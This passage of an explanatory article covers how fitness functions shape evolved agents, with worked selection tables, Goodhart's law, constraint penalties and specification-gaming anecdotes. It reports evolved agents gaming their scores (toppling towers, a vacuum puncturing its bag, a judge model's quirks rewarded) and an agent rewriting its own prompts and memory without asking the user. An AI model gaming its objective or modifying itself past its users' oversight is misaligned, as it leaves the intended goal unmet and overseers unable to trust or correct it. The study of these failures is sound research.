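# Fitness Functions for Evolving Autonomous Agents: Constraining Evolution for Reliability While Preserving Its Creativity

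## What a fitness function does and the two things asked of it

A fitness function is the rule an evolutionary algorithm uses to score its candidate solutions. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches by a simplified form of Darwinian evolution. It keeps many candidates at once, copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats. John Holland introduced the best-known kind, the genetic algorithm, in the 1970s to study adaptation in nature. Most genetic algorithms since then have been used for optimisation, according to *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021). The candidates can be autonomous agents, meaning robots or programs that choose their own actions over time. The designer of such agents writes the scoring rule rather than the behaviour, so the agents evolve whatever behaviour scores well.

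Designers want two things from such a score. The evolved agents should do the job without doing anything unacceptable along the way. The search should also be free to find solutions nobody had thought of, since otherwise there would be little reason to use evolution. These goals conflict, though how strongly is an open question.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolution happens in any medium where replication, variation and selection come together (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually random ones. An evaluator (a simulator, a test suite, sometimes a judge) tests each candidate and returns its fitness score. The algorithm then selects parents, favouring those with high scores, and makes offspring by combining two parents, altering a few details at random, or both. The offspring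 replace the old population, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of generations or until a candidate is good enough.

Suppose the candidates are controllers for a walking robot, and fitness is the number of metres the robot covers before it falls. Four controllers score 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each makes up a quarter of the population. Under the common "roulette-wheel" rule, the chance that a given draw picks a candidate as a parent is its own fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. The same candidate can come up many times. With mutation switched off, so that offspring are exact copies, the expected shares change like this:

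| Controller | Fitness | Share at the start | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 25% | 40% | 53.3% |
| B | 6 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 4 | 25% | 20% | 13.3% |
| D | 2 | 25% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Mean fitness of the population | | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

In each generation, a controller's share of the population is multiplied by the ratio of its fitness to the population's mean fitness. For A, that ratio is 8/5 in the first generation and 8/6 in the second. B's share grows at first and then stops growing, because the mean has risen to match B's unchanged fitness. In a population of 30, D would by then be down to about one copy, and an unlucky draw could remove it for good.

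That may be no loss. But suppose D falls after two metres because it is a clumsy first attempt at running, and a few mutations would turn it into the fastest gait. D would then be a stepping stone, a poor candidate from which a much better one is within reach, but its score of 2 doesn't show this. The designer can soften the selection. In a tournament, for example, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent, so a weak candidate sometimes gets through by luck if the tournament is small. Vié and colleagues say that the right amount of selection pressure depends on the problem. But softer selection can't distinguish D from the hopeless candidates, so it keeps them a little longer too.

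Almost anything a computer can copy and alter can be evolved in place of those controllers. For a robot, it is often a neural network, stored as a list of connection strengths that mutation raises or lowers. Researchers have also evolved programs for decades by rearranging their syntax trees. *AGAR* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) credits the switch to mutations generated by a language model with making this method competitive on real algorithm-design problems. In an agent built around a language model, the surrounding code, stored memory, instructions or tools may evolve. Some of these agents make the changes themselves while in use. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes add-on skills that let the OpenClaw agent rewrite its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

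### Selection with and without a stated goal

Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses together. The breeder chooses parents for a desired trait, and a fitness function makes this artificial selection explicit and automatic.

Natural selection has no such rule. Some organisms survive long enough to reproduce and others do not, and fitness is implicit in the outcome. Researchers can also build software that works this way. In Thomas Ray's 1991 system Tierra, self-copying programs share a computer's memory and nobody scores them. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes how parasites evolved there, and then parasites on the parasites.

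Both kinds of selection can operate at once. If a designer scores agents for accuracy but lets each one reproduce as soon as it finishes a task, the designer is also selecting for speed, perhaps without noticing.

### How fitness differs from reward

Reinforcement learning, the other main way to train an agent by trial and error, also relies on a number that the designer supplies, called the reward, which the agent collects as it acts. Vié and colleagues treat fitness and reward as closely related. In both cases, the designer worries about whether the number matches the goal.

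The algorithms do different things with it. A reinforcement learner tries to work out which actions deserve credit for the rewards that followed, usually by means of a recursive definition of value:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)]

The value of a situation *s* is the expected reward *r* for the next step plus γ times the value of the situation *s*′ that follows, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because each value depends on the next, credit for a reward at the end of a task can pass back to the early moves that made it possible.

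Li and colleagues argue that evolution has no counterpart to this equation, because a child is a new object rather than a later state of its parent, and nothing defines a parent's fitness in terms of its children's. Evolution therefore assigns credit by survival, which keeps or discards a candidate's good and bad parts together. In their reading, existing systems that evolve programs with language models behave as though γ were zero. These systems value a candidate for its immediate improvement in score and its contribution to the population's diversity, but not for what its descendants might become. This is the algebraic form of the problem with controller D. Li and colleagues' own system adds an estimate of each candidate's worth as an ancestor, but they left measuring the effect of a non-zero γ to future work.

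A single fitness score can hide differences in reliability. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves learning rules. Each rule trains on several simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, which gives a reward of +1 for every timestep the pole stays up. The system takes the best result from each training run, averages these results over the runs, rescales the average, and then averages across tasks. The evolutionary process uses only that final number. A learning rule whose performance peaks and then collapses can therefore get the same fitness as one that holds its peak, although a user who cared about reliability would probably prefer the second.

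*EvoRL* (2025) notes that evolutionary methods need only a crude signal, the total reward for a whole episode, so they can handle rewards that arrive late or rarely, and the designer doesn't have to invent intermediate rewards to guide the agent. However, they need many trials, and their final performance is typically lower than that of the best gradient-based reinforcement learning.

### Reliability and creativity

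Reliability means that the agents do the intended job and nothing unacceptable. Ecoffet and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner to show how agents can fail at this. If the robot is rewarded for the dirt it collects, it might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. This would be gaming the fitness function, which means scoring highly without achieving the intended goal. The robot might also break a vase, an object it never encountered in training. Its owner might also be unable to understand what it is doing or to switch it off.

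Lehman and colleagues adopt the standard definition of creativity, which is producing something both original and effective. Neither random noise nor a copy of an existing design qualifies. In one of their examples, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution wires each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers by small corrections. Some of the evolved robots instead backed into the light, and others spun towards it in lopsided circles. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its course in time. It was also less sensitive to differences between individual robots and less likely to leave them stuck in corners. The unusual solution was more reliable here, so the demands for reliability and creativity do not always conflict.

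Both definitions refer to the intended goal, but the algorithm has only the score. When simulated creatures that were meant to walk were scored by average ground speed, evolution once produced tall, rigid creatures that simply fell over. Counting only movement made on the feet with the body upright would rule out these creatures. It would also rule out a gait that appeared when Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved walking styles for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep going after breaking a leg or a motor. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait would fall in the category where no foot ever did. But one simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which might be a useful gait for a robot with damaged feet.

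The loose score allows both the tower and the elbow-walker, while the tight one rules out both. A cleverer fix could rule out only the tower, but the designer would have to see the tower first to know what to target.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Social scientists had described the same problem in human institutions. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

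Campbell's law makes the broader claim that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor (Campbell, 2011, in an essay from 1976). In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators if the teaching aimed at general competence, but that making the score the goal spoiled both the indicator and the teaching. He also cited police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, where a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, in many cases probably ones he had not committed.

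Lehman and colleagues apply both laws to fitness functions. They think the gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common surprise in the field, partly because a loophole is often easier to reach than the real goal. Their evidence is 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, which show the variety of such failures better than their frequency. Unlike the Texarkana contractors in Campbell's example, who presumably knew what they were doing, an evolving population can exploit a loophole without any motive. If a mutation raises the score in a way the designer overlooked, selection spreads it through the same arithmetic that took controller A from 25 to 53 per cent.

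The same arithmetic also produces useful discoveries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 further cases from across machine learning. One is AlphaGo's Move 37, which went against what Go players learn from childhood and helped the program win the game. The paper contrasts these successes with an imaginary cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by pushing things under tables. It argues that the same optimisation process can drive both, so the problem is to align these systems without making them less creative.

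### The tension between control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues set out this problem for open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things, as biological evolution does, rather than stop at one target. They asked whether and how people can constrain such a search so that its products are safe. To illustrate, they imagined two societies trying to develop some technology. In one, scientists study what they like and share everything, including discoveries that would make better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it, and progress suffers badly.

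They distinguish kinds of search by how directly the reward expresses the designer's goal. In directed search, they say, the reward is nearly always a straight translation of the goal, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which pressures will produce something good along the way. An experimenter hoping for intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, as in natural evolution. Novelty search moves further from any goal and rewards behaviour for being unlike what came before. Because such rewards specify little or nothing about the intended goal, the designer is like someone regulating an economy, who can influence the conditions but has much less influence over the products.

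If the agents can learn, they may also come to pursue something other than what the search rewarded. Hunger, for example, once helped people survive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

The line between directed and open-ended search is less clear than this suggests. Rewarding ground speed looked like a direct translation of "walk", but it produced towers. The evidence that Ecoffet and colleagues took from biology is also mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and tamed foxes within 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to deliberate shaping afterwards. But cane toads did great ecological damage in Australia and had no effect on the problem they were introduced to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that existing experiments did not settle whether the tension can be resolved.

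They were not even sure that a gap between what a search rewards and what its agents pursue is always a fault. Much of what people value, such as justice or intellectual life, exists because humans do not devote themselves solely to reproduction. This is difficult to turn into design advice, because it rests on a single run of evolution and the people judging the result are products of that run.

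In a later position paper, Sheth and colleagues apply the tension described by Ecoffet and colleagues to agents built on language models, but don't test it. They add that guidance that suits an agent today may stop working as the agent and its surroundings change.

Restricting a search may make it less inventive, and rewarding something other than the goal may give the designer less control. Either claim could be true without the other. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested a small experiment that bears on both, in which a novelty search has to find as many different behaviours as it can without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall.

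## Choosing what to reward: the behaviour or the result

A designer who wants a robot to stay clear of walls can reward a behaviour they expect to work, such as turning whenever the front sensors detect something close. They can also reward only the result, which is not hitting anything, however the robot manages that. Many fitness functions mix the two, and the mix determines how much of the solution evolution still has to find.

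### Seven classes of fitness function

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys experiments that evolved robot controllers, and sorts their fitness functions by how much prior knowledge of the solution each contains. It calls a term in a fitness function behavioural if the term measures how the robot acts, and aggregate if it measures what the robot has achieved. The table lists the survey's seven classes of fitness function and shows how each might score a robot that has to reach a lamp.

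| Class | Prior knowledge | Possible score for reaching a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | How closely the motor commands match a recording of a person driving the robot there |
| Behavioural | High | Time spent facing the lamp and moving forwards |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Driving straight at first, and later turning towards the light |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, plus time spent facing it |
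| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, first in an empty room and later among walls |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reaching the lamp before a rival that can push the robot away |
| Aggregate | Very low | Whether the robot reached the lamp |

Training data are appropriate for a robot meant to imitate someone. But for a complex task, a designer who could compile good enough examples would usually know enough to write the controller by hand.

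A behavioural score needs no recordings, and it can separate clumsy robots from slightly less clumsy ones early in evolution. But the robots evolve the rewarded behaviour whether or not it helps with the task. Nelson and colleagues describe an eight-legged robot from 1998 whose score rewarded a specific response to each of four sensor conditions, such as backing away when something pressed the bumper. They saw this as programming a known solution "in a roundabout way".

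Functional incremental scores change as the population improves. At the University of Sussex in 1994, Inman Harvey and colleagues wanted a camera-guided robot to approach a triangle and avoid a rectangle. They first rewarded it for moving away from the opposite wall, then for approaching a single target, and finally for telling the two shapes apart, with 20 generations for each stage. Each stage started from the best robot of the previous one, so the population had already evolved on simpler tasks before it attempted the full one. The drawback is that the designer has to plan the intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and for a hard task there is no guarantee that anyone can.

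Tailored scores combine behavioural terms with some measure of success. Even a term that looks neutral can contain an assumption. For example, rewarding a robot for how close it ends up to the lamp assumes that closer is better, which is wrong if the only route to the lamp starts by leading away from it (a case of deception).

In environmental incremental evolution, the score stays fixed while the environment gets harder. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a peg and drop it outside an arena, and its score depended only on how soon it finished. It started its early trials holding the peg, later ones facing a peg, and the final ones anywhere in the arena. Stefano Nolfi had evolved almost the same behaviour in 1997 with a score so detailed that only one overall strategy could evolve. His robots succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts, both in simulation and in reality,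 whereas the later experiment was run only in simulation. The later experiment's simpler score did not remove all prior knowledge, because the stages reflected how the designer expected the robot to do the task.

In competitive evolution, opponents supply the difficulty. When Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved a pursuing robot and a fleeing one, the prey's score was the fraction of the trial that passed before contact, and the predator's score was the remainder. Neither formula rewarded a particular way of chasing or escaping. Both populations became competent within about 25 generations, but their performance then rose and fell in cycles. Beating the current opponents shows only that a robot is better than they are. Testing robots against a "hall of fame" of earlier champions reduced the cycling somewhat.

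An aggregate score measures only the outcome. For a robot dog that had to push a ball, the score was the distance between the ball's first and last positions. Such a score leaves the method open but gives selection little information. To compensate, the experimenters averaged several trials per controller.

### The obstacle-avoidance score

The best-known behavioural score comes from Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*. Their robot, the Khepera, was a disc 55 mm across with two wheels, six infrared proximity sensors on one side and two on the other. It had to keep moving round a narrow, looped corridor without hitting the walls. At each step it earned

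Φ = *V* (1 − √Δ*v*) (1 − *i*)

Here *V* is the average speed of the two wheels, in whichever direction they turn. Δ*v* is the difference between their signed speeds, so it is zero when the robot drives straight and largest when the wheels turn in opposite directions at full speed. *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three run from 0 to 1. The factors therefore reward speed, straightness and distance from obstacles. The square root increases the penalty for small deviations, so a Δ*v* of only 0.01 lowers the score by a tenth.

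The next table shows this calculation for three robots in the same part of the corridor, where *i* is 0.4. The good driver travels at 60 per cent of full speed and curves slightly (Δ*v* = 0.02). The last column shows the result of averaging the factors instead of multiplying them.

| Robot | Speed | Straightness | Distance from obstacles | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 |
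| Spinning at full speed | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Driving well | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the factors gives a robot a score of zero if any factor is zero, whereas averaging them gives two useless robots each more than three quarters of the good driver's score. Multiplication still rewards some spinning, because a robot spinning at half speed would earn about 0.09. Most robots in the first generations rotated in place, but by about the fiftieth generation, the best ones drove smooth laps and never touched the walls.

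This score prescribes a good deal, but it still allowed results that nobody had planned. The best robots never went above 48 mm/s, although the score rewards speed and the motors could reach 80 mm/s. Their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so at higher speeds they would often have hit a wall before detecting it. The robots also came to travel with the six-sensor side in front, even though the formula gives the same score in both directions. Those that went the other way tended to get stuck in corners or fail to detect a collision at the side, and they soon disappeared from the population.

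If the designer had instead scored the result, using the time a robot survives without a crash, all three robots in the table would have got full marks. Distance travelled separates them, and it has worked in practice. Nelson and colleagues report a LEGO robot with touch sensors that had to drive round a circuit with small obstacles along its walls. Its score was the length of its path, measured by a trailing wheel. After 20 generations, the best controller drove slightly faster than a hand-written one and avoided the obstacles. An aggregate score can therefore work, provided that the designer picks a result a parked robot can't achieve.

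### Rewriting a score after it fails

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated animals together, and some of the creatures gained ground speed by falling over. A tall body converts its height into speed as it topples, and some creatures added a somersault to travel further. Lehman and colleagues describe the remedy, which was to let each creature settle at the start of the trial and begin scoring only once its stance had no energy left to release.

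This prevented agents from gaining fitness by toppling over. It did not specify a gait, though it did add a little prior knowledge. Nelson and colleagues note that a later experiment with LEGO robots, which scored only distance, was technically no longer aggregate because its designers had included a settling period.

The fix also applied only to that test. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), unlike in the earlier system, creatures competed with one another, this time for control of a cube. Some again evolved to be very tall and won by falling onto the cube before their opponents arrived. Sims responded by making taller creatures start further back.

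Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first measured the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that did nothing. He then measured how far the block that began closest to the ground rose above it. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

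Round figures for three imaginary creatures show what each measure allows:

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest rise of the block that started lowest | Greatest gap beneath the whole creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 15 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Head on a 100 cm pole, somersaulting | 80 cm | 70 cm | Close to 0 cm |

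The third measure tracks whichever part is lowest at each moment, so swinging one foot upwards gains nothing while the head is near the ground. Sims had used this measure for his own jumpers. It doesn't specify legs, a crouch or any other method of jumping, and in this respect it is no more prescriptive than the two that failed. It is just a better description of a jump. (Some of Sims's creatures still got into the air through a bug in the collision code, a fault in the simulator that better scoring would not have removed.)

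### Combining several goals

Designers usually want more than speed or height. In *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021) observe that most studies in the field ignore energy use, which limits the robots' practical value. They added a battery model to their simulator and included energy consumption in the fitness evaluation.

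A common way to combine goals is a weighted sum. The designer puts each goal on the same scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose four gaits have the following marks for speed and for economy of energy:

| Gait | Speed | Economy | Score at 55% speed, 45% economy | Score at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.630** | 0.600 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.613 | **0.625** |
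| R | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.590 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.533 | 0.525 |

Moving five percentage points of weight from speed to economy changes the winner from a fast, wasteful gait to a slow, economical one. Few designers could say in advance why speed should have a weight of 55 per cent rather than 50. A worse problem is that no choice of weights would make gait R, the compromise, the winner. Even when speed has a weight of about 53 per cent, where P and Q tie, R scores below both.

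Pareto selection needs no weights. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. It discards S because R beats it on both speed and economy. It keeps P, Q and R, and the designer can choose among them after seeing what they do.

Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested selection on several separate goals in maze navigation, flocking and a task that required robots to collaborate. They report that it produced more varied behaviour by exploring different trade-offs between the goals, and that it avoided some of the dead ends that a combined score can create. They could also add goals that were proxies for the behaviour they wanted, or that helped only early in evolution.

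The method still relies on the designer's choice of goals. In one experiment in Nelson and colleagues' survey, a flight controller had to find a beacon and circle it. The controller evolved for 200 generations with distance to the beacon as its only goal, then for another 400 with four separate goals, including flying level on the way and avoiding abrupt changes of roll. The designer didn't have to weigh level flight against distance, but still had to know that level flight mattered.

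Pareto selection can also protect useless candidates. If a fifth gait is standing still, it will have the best possible score for economy, so no gait that moves can displace it. A weighted sum would count its zero for speed against it. The designer can rule it out by requiring a minimum speed, which is a constraint rather than a goal.

### A language model as part of the score

Some goals are hard to measure at all. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used a language model to mark them. Their system, ASI-Arch, searches for neural-network architectures, meaning the arrangement of a network's components. Language models propose each design, write its code and analyse the results. The system trains a small version of the design and compares it with an existing one called DeltaNet. The score is

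Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ*loss*) + σ(Δ*benchmark*) + *judge*]

Δ*loss* is the improvement in the network's prediction error, and Δ*benchmark* is the improvement on a set of tests. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The judge is a language model that gives a mark between 0 and 1 for qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty.

Xu and colleagues squashed the measured gains so that no single metric could dominate. With the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), for example, the output rises by 0.23 when *x* goes from 0 to 1 but by only 0.03 when *x* goes from 3 to 4, so an equal gain earns about an eighth of the credit.

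This changed the balance of the score during the search, although each term kept its nominal weight of one third. The fitness of the 50 best candidates climbed steeply over roughly the first 400 samples, and its growth slowed at around 900. Raw loss and benchmark results were still improving, but these gains now added little to fitness. The judge's mark was not squashed, so it had more influence over which designs became parents.

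Xu and colleagues intended this shift because they wanted the later search to favour refined and varied designs. They point out that the judge's marks rose steadily throughout the run. This is weak evidence of refinement, since selection tends to raise whatever is rewarded, including features that match the judge's quirks. They also found that about 78 per cent of the best architectures discovered after sample 900 had parents from before it. They interpret this as a broad search that built on strong early designs, but it would also fit scores that had become too similar to separate new designs from old ones.

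They retested five of the designs at a larger scale. The average improvement over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and 0.29 points on six new ones, so the gains partly carried over. The retest couldn't show whether scoring the designs for elegance had helped.

A judge of this kind is hard to place among the seven classes because it contains much prior knowledge about good designs, but none of it appears in the formula. A language model could also write the fitness function. The designer could then read and edit the assumptions in it, as with any other formula, although they would be the model's assumptions about a good solution. The choice between prescribing a behaviour and prescribing a result would remain.

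### Whether looser scores produce more novelty

Nelson and colleagues argue that aggregate scores allow more novel behaviour, while detailed ones mostly refine a strategy the designer already had in mind. Their best support may be Floreano and Mondada's *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, the sequel to the obstacle-avoidance experiment. It dropped straightness from the score and kept only speed and distance from obstacles. The robot now had a simulated battery that ran down, and a lamp marked the charger. The formula did not include the charger, which stood next to a wall, where the robot lost points for being close to an obstacle. The robots still evolved to return to the charger periodically and leave again, because a robot with an empty battery stops earning points for speed. Their neural networks had also developed an internal map of the arena that nobody had designed.

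But Floreano and Mondada had also changed the robot's situation by giving it a battery that needed recharging. Without the battery, returning home would not have helped the robot, however loosely the fitness function was defined.

The same question arises in *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*. Bird, Husbands and colleagues wanted to influence the robot's drawings as little as possible, so they avoided rewarding any particular pattern. In one experiment the robot earned a point for each scattered spot of "food" its line crossed, and used up energy while the pen was down. Across several versions of the experiment, the robots drew fans of curves, loops, circles and spirals.

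The loose score permitted all these patterns, but changes to the robot produced the differences between them. In the first version, the fittest robots all drew much the same fan of curves, spaced just wider than a food spot so that the robots rarely crossed the same spot twice. The loops appeared when Bird and colleagues halved the number of neurons, and the circles and spirals appeared when they simulated the motors more realistically.

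Another of Bird and colleagues' scores rewarded the robot for raising or lowering its pen when it detected a line. Robots that did moderately well drove to a corner and went back and forth over a single mark. The researchers thought a more explicit score, with artistic knowledge built in, was worth exploring if the aim was to exhibit the drawings.

Direct comparisons are scarce. In one, researchers evolved a box-pushing robot with four different scores, all of which produced reasonably competent robots. The simplest score, the distance the box moved minus half the final gap between box and robot, used the least prior knowledge and produced the best robots. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the designers' ideas about a good solution may not have helped, but acknowledge that the result was not truly statistically significant. The result also concerns how well the robots pushed, and gives little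 evidence of how original they were. Seven years after the survey, *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) still found only a few publications that measured how different fitness functions affect a robot's performance.

Another problem with the argument is that the seven classes rank scores by how much the designer put in, not by how novel the resulting solutions are. Nelson and colleagues reason that if two systems evolve the same ability, the one with the less informative score must have learned more from its environment. That seems right, but a robot can learn an ordinary solution by itself. Even a score near the prescriptive end of the ranking produced the Khepera's cruising speed and preferred front. The evidence better supports the modest claim that a detailed score can exclude solutions than the claim that a loose one will produce new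 ones.

### When there is nothing to select

A loose score can also prevent the search from getting started. For example, a robot that must find objects and carry them to a nest might be scored on the number of objects there at the end. If a random controller has a one-in-a-million chance of delivering even one, a population of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of never scoring in 100 generations, or 10,000 trials. Every fitness would then be zero, and selection would have no basis for preferring one parent to another. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. Matteini (2018), in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks*, calls it the main cause of failure on complex tasks.

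Nelson and colleagues found that aggregate scores alone had worked for the great majority of tasks researchers had tried up to 2008. Those tasks were simple, and even the most complex behaviours combined only three or four abilities. Their survey also probably leaves out many failures, because experiments that produce no working robot tend not to be published.

One remedy is to prescribe behaviour only until the population can manage without it. Nelson tried this with teams of robots that competed to find each other's goal in a maze. Until a controller in the population could win a game, the score depended mainly on how far a robot travelled. After that, it depended on wins, draws and losses. The best evolved controllers could eventually compete with ones people had written for the same game.

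Another option is to make the task easier at first. Matteini describes a predator that failed to evolve against a fast prey. Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen then gave it a series of eight tasks, the first with a prey that stood still and the last identical to the original. Its fitness dropped at each change and then recovered, and it ended with a high score on the original task. Josh Bongard varied the robot's body as well. Evolving a legged robot to approach a light took 30 hours of computing when he tried it directly, and less than 10 when the robot started without legs and acquired them later. Such schedules don't always help, though. Nelson compared progressively harder mazes with a single fixed one and found no clear advantage for either.

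All these schedules bring back some of the prior knowledge that an aggregate score was supposed to avoid. Matteini also describes a way for the population to set its own schedule. The reward for catching a particular prey shrinks as more of the other predators catch it, so the most valuable tasks are always the ones that only a few can do. This took more generations than a schedule the researchers had tuned by hand, but did much better than starting with the full task.

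## Ruling out unacceptable solutions with constraints and penalties

A good score measures how well a candidate achieves the designer's goal, but many requirements have little to do with that goal. A hospital delivery robot should be fast, but it must also stay out of the operating theatre. Staying out is a constraint, a condition that a candidate must meet to be acceptable, whatever its score. A candidate that meets every constraint is called feasible. The designer has to identify the constraints and then decide what the algorithm should do with candidates that break them.

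### Requirements that experts don't think to mention

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Lehman and colleagues also tell a similar story about carbon. William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, like the hollow cage of a buckyball. The physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms served as the fitness function. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point. After the model was patched, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

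Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often leave out the implicit knowledge of experts. This does no harm when experts design the solutions themselves, because they apply that knowledge before they propose anything. For example, no lens designer would propose a lens thicker than a house, so nobody writes down a rule against it. When Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions, his fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, which presumably worked well enough on layouts that geologists had drawn. But it gave very high scores to chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that an expert rejected on sight.

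The same thing can happen on real machinery, and with other learning methods. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists running the reactor had not thought possible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, said a human engineer would never have used the coils that way. The physicists asked the team not to repeat it because they feared the machine would eventually break.

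In most of these cases, an expert could see what was wrong just by looking at the result. Showing early results to an expert is therefore an easy way to find missing constraints. The carbon search suggests that this may take several rounds, since adding one constraint can reveal that another is missing.

### Discarding or penalising violators

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to discard every candidate that breaks it. This works if feasible candidates are common, but in one of the test problems in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998), they make up only about 0.5 per cent of the search space. A random population of 70, the size Deb used, then has about a 70 per cent chance of containing no feasible candidate, which would leave the algorithm with nothing to breed from. Discarding also makes no distinction between candidates that narrowly break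 a constraint and those that break it badly.

A penalty makes the distinction. If *f*(*x*) is a cost that the designer wants to minimise, the penalised cost is

*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *R* Σ ⟨*g*ⱼ(*x*)⟩²

Here ⟨*g*ⱼ(*x*)⟩ is the amount by which candidate *x* breaks constraint *j*, or zero if *x* meets it. The weight *R* sets how much violations matter compared with cost. Each constraint can have its own weight, but designers often rescale the constraints so that one weight is enough.

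Suppose a bracket's cost equals its thickness *x*, and the bracket must be at least 1 cm thick. For thinner brackets, *F* = *x* + *R*(1 − *x*)², which is lowest at *x* = 1 − 1/(2*R*). With *R* = 1, the best-scoring bracket is 0.5 cm thick. With *R* = 10 it is 0.95 cm, and with *R* = 100 it is 0.995 cm. The best-scoring bracket is too thin for every *R*, though a large *R* makes the shortfall negligible.

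A large *R* also causes problems, as Deb found when using a genetic algorithm to design a welded beam, a standard engineering test. The algorithm chose four dimensions to minimise the beam's cost, subject to five constraints, including limits on stress and buckling. The best known design cost 2.38. Deb ran the algorithm 50 times with each of several weights. With *R* = 1, 13 of the runs never found a feasible beam in 40,080 evaluations, and only three came within 10 per cent of the best known cost. With larger weights, all 50 runs found feasible beams, but in most runs even the best beam cost over 50 per cent more than the best known design. The first feasible beam had such an advantage over the rest of the population that its copies took over before the search could find a better one.

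An adaptive penalty changes during the run. The designer might start with a small *R*, so that the population can spread out, and raise it later. Such schedules also have settings that need tuning. Deb cites a comparison by Zbigniew Michalewicz and Marc Schoenauer, who found that each sophisticated method did well on some problems and badly on others. They recommended the plain fixed penalty as more robust. In *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang and colleagues (2007) describe an algorithm that uses one scheme while every candidate is infeasible, another when the population is mixed, and a third once every candidate is feasible. On 13 test functions, it matched or beat some of the leading methods of the time.

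### Comparing candidates without a weight

Deb's own method needs no *R*. It relies on tournaments between two candidates and follows three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the lower cost wins.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

The equivalent formula is

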